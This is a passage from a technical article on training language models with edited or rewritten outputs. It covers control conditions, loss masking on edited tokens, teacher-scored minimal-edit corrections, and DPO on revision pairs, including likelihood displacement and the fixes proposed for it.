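| Unedited outputs and the original model | The effect of self-training, including sampling settings and repeated passes |
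| Neutral edits and unedited outputs | The effect of disturbing the model's text at all |
| Real rewrites and neutral edits | The effect of this rewrite, wording and content together |
| Scrambled rewrites and neutral edits | The effect of the rewrite's form without its meaning |
| Real and scrambled rewrites | The value of content that fits the question |

For example, suppose that nearly all answers to new questions end with advice after training on either the real or the scrambled rewrites. If the advice is relevant 60% of the time after training on the real rewrites and 10% after training on the scrambled ones, the model learned something about relevance from the real rewrites. If the two figures are equal, it learned only to end with advice. Counting answers that contain the word "check" would not reveal this difference, so at least one measure has to depend on meaning.

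The unedited set matters because training a model on its own outputs has effects even when no rewrite rule is applied. Chen and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT mainly because it trains on text the current model produces, not because of its penalty on drift or the way it calculates rewards. If the rewrites were compared only with someone else's reference answers, a benefit of training on the model's own text could be mistaken for a benefit of the rule.

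The neutral edit is harder to design. It should match the real edit in length, position and how improbable its tokens were under the starting model, because improbable sentences produce larger gradients than predictable ones. It should also appear with the same kinds of prompt, because a harmless phrase can acquire a meaning from the contexts it appears in, as Kim and Kim's "Thank you for asking!" shows. For a rule that deletes text, the neutral version would delete equally long passages at random. The scrambled version could cut each answer using the pattern of cuts the real rule made in a different answer.

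All four sets need the same prompts, sampling settings and number of passes. If a filter rejects the real rewrite for some prompt, the developer should drop that prompt from every set. Otherwise, the set of real rewrites will also have the easiest questions. Training three times on each set, to estimate chance variation, takes 12 runs in total. Using a small model makes this practical, but the results may not hold for a larger one, as the *MIXSD* experiments on forgetting showed.

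The tests should include prompts unlike the training data, since the loss doesn't measure performance on them. For the advice rule, these might include questions that need no advice, conversations with several turns, and tasks the model carries out on its own. The tests should also measure general ability and variety. A rule that improves answers about travel but adds irrelevant warnings to computer programs would look like a success if the developer tested only travel questions.

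### Training only on the edited tokens

The simplest way to narrow the training signal is to leave unedited tokens out of the loss. *HyperEdit* (2025), which trains models to edit text on request, gives a formula for this. A program aligns the original with the edited text by finding their longest common subsequence, the longest series of tokens that appears in both in the same order. It sets m = 1 for each inserted or replaced token in the edited text and m = 0 for the others. The loss is then

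−Σ mₜ ln p(yₜ | earlier text) / Σ mₜ

where yₜ is token t of the edited text. *HyperEdit* adds this to the ordinary SFT loss with equal weight, so the unedited tokens still count, but less.

Leaving unedited tokens out of the loss takes little effort, because the developer needs only the original outputs and a program to align them with the rewrites. However, the benefit may be small. Unedited tokens that follow unedited text already have an expected gradient of about zero, so leaving them out mainly removes noise and reduces memorisation on repeated passes. The model can still learn a shortcut in the edited tokens.

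The mask can make a stock phrase more common. If a rule adds "As far as I know" to a random half of the answers, ordinary SFT teaches the model to use it about half the time. If the loss covers only edited tokens, answers without the phrase contribute nothing to it, so the model minimises the loss by always using the phrase. Adding the two losses would produce a rate in between.

Deletions can leave no tokens to train on. If the rule removes the final sentence of the answer about the train, every remaining token also appears in the original, so the mask is zero throughout and the formula divides by zero. A developer who wants to teach a deletion has to train on the token that follows each cut, and the model will still lose whatever content the rule removes.

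Masking also cannot give a model an ability it lacks, which may be why the model's corrections did not become more successful when McKenzie and colleagues trained on corrections alone.

A related method, FIGA, uses both the original answer and its revision to decide which parts of an answer to encourage. It comes from a 2023 paper that shares the title *Beyond Imitation* with the later work on self-distillation. The model trained with FIGA scored 3.2 points higher than the fine-tuned model it started from.

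### Scoring a correction without writing it

Ye, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Edit, Don't Imitate*, avoid rewritten targets altogether. They trained models that read images to solve geometry problems, which small models often get wrong because they misread the diagram. The method works as follows:

1. The student model sees the diagram and the question, and writes eight solutions.
2. A program checks the final answers. Reinforcement learning rewards the correct solutions.
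3. For each wrong solution, a second model, the teacher, receives the student's text, a written description of the diagram and a correct solution. Its instructions are to fix the errors with the smallest possible edits.
4. The teacher never writes the corrected version. A program reads off the probability it gives to each token the student wrote.
5. Training lowers the probability of the tokens that the teacher finds less likely than the student did, and ignores all the others.

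Only about 2% of the tokens in wrong solutions pass the last step. In one example, a student confused two sides of a triangle. When the teacher had the description but no instruction to make minimal edits, it gave 224 of the 515 tokens, many of them in correct passages, a lower probability than the student did. With the instruction, the program selected a position in the phrase that contained the error.

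The table shows the percentage of problems that models with 2 and 8 billion parameters solved on the first attempt. The training problems came from Geometry3K, so the MathVerse test is less similar to the training data.

| Training | 2B, Geometry3K | 2B, MathVerse | 8B, Geometry3K | 8B, MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 37.8 | 49.1 | 51.1 |
| SFT on correct solutions | 39.2 | 35.4 | 59.9 | 47.8 |
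| Reinforcement learning only | 44.7 | 42.1 | 66.4 | 55.1 |
| Teacher with description, all tokens | 48.7 | 40.0 | 70.8 | 58.2 |
| Minimal edit, larger teacher | 55.4 | 45.8 | 69.9 | 59.0 |
| Minimal edit, same-size teacher | 49.8 | 46.9 | 69.3 | 53.0 |

SFT improved results on Geometry3K, the familiar test, but worsened them on the other test. A developer who tested only on Geometry3K would have missed the decline. The minimal-edit method improved results on both tests.

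The minimal-edit method's advantage over training on all tokens is less certain. On Geometry3K, the two methods were about equal for the larger student. For the smaller student, the minimal-edit teacher was also given a correct solution, and without it the student scored 47.1%, slightly below the all-token method. The result depended heavily on the weight given to the corrections. The chosen weight of 0.01 produced 55.4%, while 0.005 and 0.05 produced 43.2% and 40.7%, no better than reinforcement learning alone.

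Ye and colleagues also ran a test close to the meaningless edit of equal size. When they selected 2% of the tokens at random, training became unstable and accuracy fell sharply, so small corrections work only in the right places. The test is an imperfect placebo because the teacher was given the student's text and tended to favour copying it. It therefore favoured most of the randomly selected tokens, and these contributed to the loss with the opposite sign from the tokens the real method selects.

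The researchers estimate that the method needs 7% less computation per training step than ordinary distillation for the larger student and 13% more for the smaller one. The estimate excludes describing every diagram and generating up to 32 solutions per problem to find a correct one. The method also needs answers that a program can check, so it would be hard to use for tone or advice.

No rewriter produces a target, so the student has no template or shortened answer to copy. Some errors remain because the selection misses some tokens that repeat a mistake. Rewarding correct answers can also reinforce bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. The description passes Robert and Qader's test because the student could have read the same facts from the diagram.

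### Using the original and the revision as a pair

A developer who has both versions of an answer can train the model to prefer the revision. DPO does this with the loss

−ln σ(β[ln(π(w)/π₀(w)) − ln(π(l)/π₀(l))])

where w is the preferred answer, l is the rejected one, π is the model in training and π₀ is the model before training. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and β scales it. If the two answers start with the same words, the terms for those words cancel, so the loss depends only on what happens from the first difference onward.

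*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 32,000 prompts. The rejected answers came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model being trained. GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger model, revised each answer while keeping most of it intact. For comparison, GPT-4 Turbo also wrote answers from scratch and, separately, chose the better of two answers by Llama.

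The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on a test of hard questions with known answers. APO-zero, the researchers' own loss, explicitly raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one.

| Preferred answer | SFT on it alone | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision of Llama's answer | +0.9 | +2.8 | +4.4 |
| New answer by GPT-4 Turbo | +2.7 | −4.4 | −12.0 |
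| Better of two Llama answers | +2.6 | +2.7 | +2.2 |

The revisions were the least useful targets for SFT but the most useful for preference pairs, because more of the differences between a revision and the original are improvements. A new answer differs from the original in many irrelevant ways, and preference training rewards all of these differences.

DPO's advantage over SFT is uncertain, because on an earlier version of the test, DPO on the revisions lowered accuracy by an average of 1.7 points, while APO-zero raised it by 2.9. The paper's headline gain of 7.65 points is for the best of 18 saved versions of the model, chosen by its score on the same test. The revisions differed from the originals by an average of 1,108 single-character edits, so they were not very small. For models that read images, *VaPR* (2025) found that targeted editing kept the two answers in a pair closer in style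 and length than other methods did, even when the answers were long.

### When both answers become less likely

Training with DPO on similar pairs also risks making both answers less probable, because the loss depends on the gap between them and can fall even when both probabilities drop. Suppose the log-probability of the revision falls from −10 to −15 and that of the original falls from −12 to −25. The gap grows from 2 to 10, but the revision becomes about 150 times less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement, because the lost probability has to go to some other answer.

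As a simplified example, suppose a model represents each word by two numbers, one for negation and one for mildness, with "No" at (3, 1), "Never" at (3, −1) and "Yes" at (−3, 2). Training it to prefer "No" to "Never" moves its internal state in the direction of the difference between them, (0, 2), where negation cancels out because both words have the same value for it. Each step of (0, 2) raises the score of "No" by 2 and the score of "Yes" by 4, so with enough training "Yes" overtakes "No".

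This also happens in real models. When Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. In a more serious case, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preferences meant to make it refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

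A score based on the model's internal representations predicted which preference pairs would be harmful to train on. The score is a·b − |a|², where a and b are the sums of those representations over the preferred and rejected answers, and a high score marks a risky pair. Removing high-scoring pairs preserved refusals better than adding an SFT term to the loss. Measures that compared only the tokens did not identify the harmful pairs reliably, so similar wording does not always make a pair harmful. Even so, a filter such as RAFT's, which keeps only restatements close to the original in meaning, would be a poor way to choose preference pairs.

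Later work broadly agrees that similar pairs contribute to displacement, although *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers have measured similarity in different ways. It also points out that displacement can be especially harmful in mathematics, where few answers are correct and the lost probability is likely to go to a wrong one. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one training step on one pair raised the preferred answer's probability, but steps on many related pairs interfered with one another. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) reports the problem outside DPO, in reinforcement learning with tools, when wrong attempts resemble right ones.

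Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026, *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*) traced much of the fall in the probability of preferred answers to a few tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DPO changed the log-probability of most tokens by less than 2.5, but the log-probability of the worst-affected token in an answer typically fell by about 10, which makes that token about 22,000 times less likely. This may explain why a model can write better answers after DPO even though the preferred answers in its training data have become less probable.

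Several changes to the loss reduce displacement:

- *DPO-Shift* (2025) multiplies the rejected answer's term by a factor below 1, so that pushing it down earns less.
- *ACPO* (2026) puts most of the pressure on the rejected answer. In tests on models that read images, the preferred answer then stayed fairly steady, whereas under DPO it rose briefly and then declined.
- *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the penalty for drifting from the original model. If t is an answer's new probability divided by its old one, the penalty f(t) must not have its lowest point below t = 1. Ordinary DPO corresponds to t ln t, which is lowest at about 0.37. The paper proves that this condition is necessary, but not that it is enough.
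- Im and colleagues penalise any change in the combined probability of the two answers, averaged per token. If three possible answers start at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and the pair contains the first two, their total should stay near 0.7, which leaves the third where it was.

With the last of these, Llama's win rate against GPT-4 on general instructions rose to 25.0%, compared with 21.7% for DPO and 18.8% before training. Its average on seven general tests rose by 3.0 points, whereas DPO lowered it by 3.3. Adding an SFT term instead cut the win rate to 4.1%. With a different preference loss, however, the penalty made OLMo-7B worse on the general tests. These experiments used ordinary preference data, so they do not show how well the penalty works on pairs made by small revisions.

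Preference training takes more compute than SFT because the developer must process two answers per prompt and, for DPO, also score both with the original model. A reward for improvement, as in SCoRe, avoids fixed pairs but requires new samples throughout training.

Training on pairs also keeps the main faults of a mechanical rule, and may strengthen them. If every revision ends with the same sentence and no original does, that sentence is the most reliable difference, and the loss rewards it directly. If the rule deletes assumptions, the model learns to avoid answers that state them as well as to imitate answers that don't. Even ordinary preference data can strongly affect form. In three series of public models that Wang and colleagues examined, the share of answers with heavy formatting rose by 15 to 24 percentage points between SFT and DPO.
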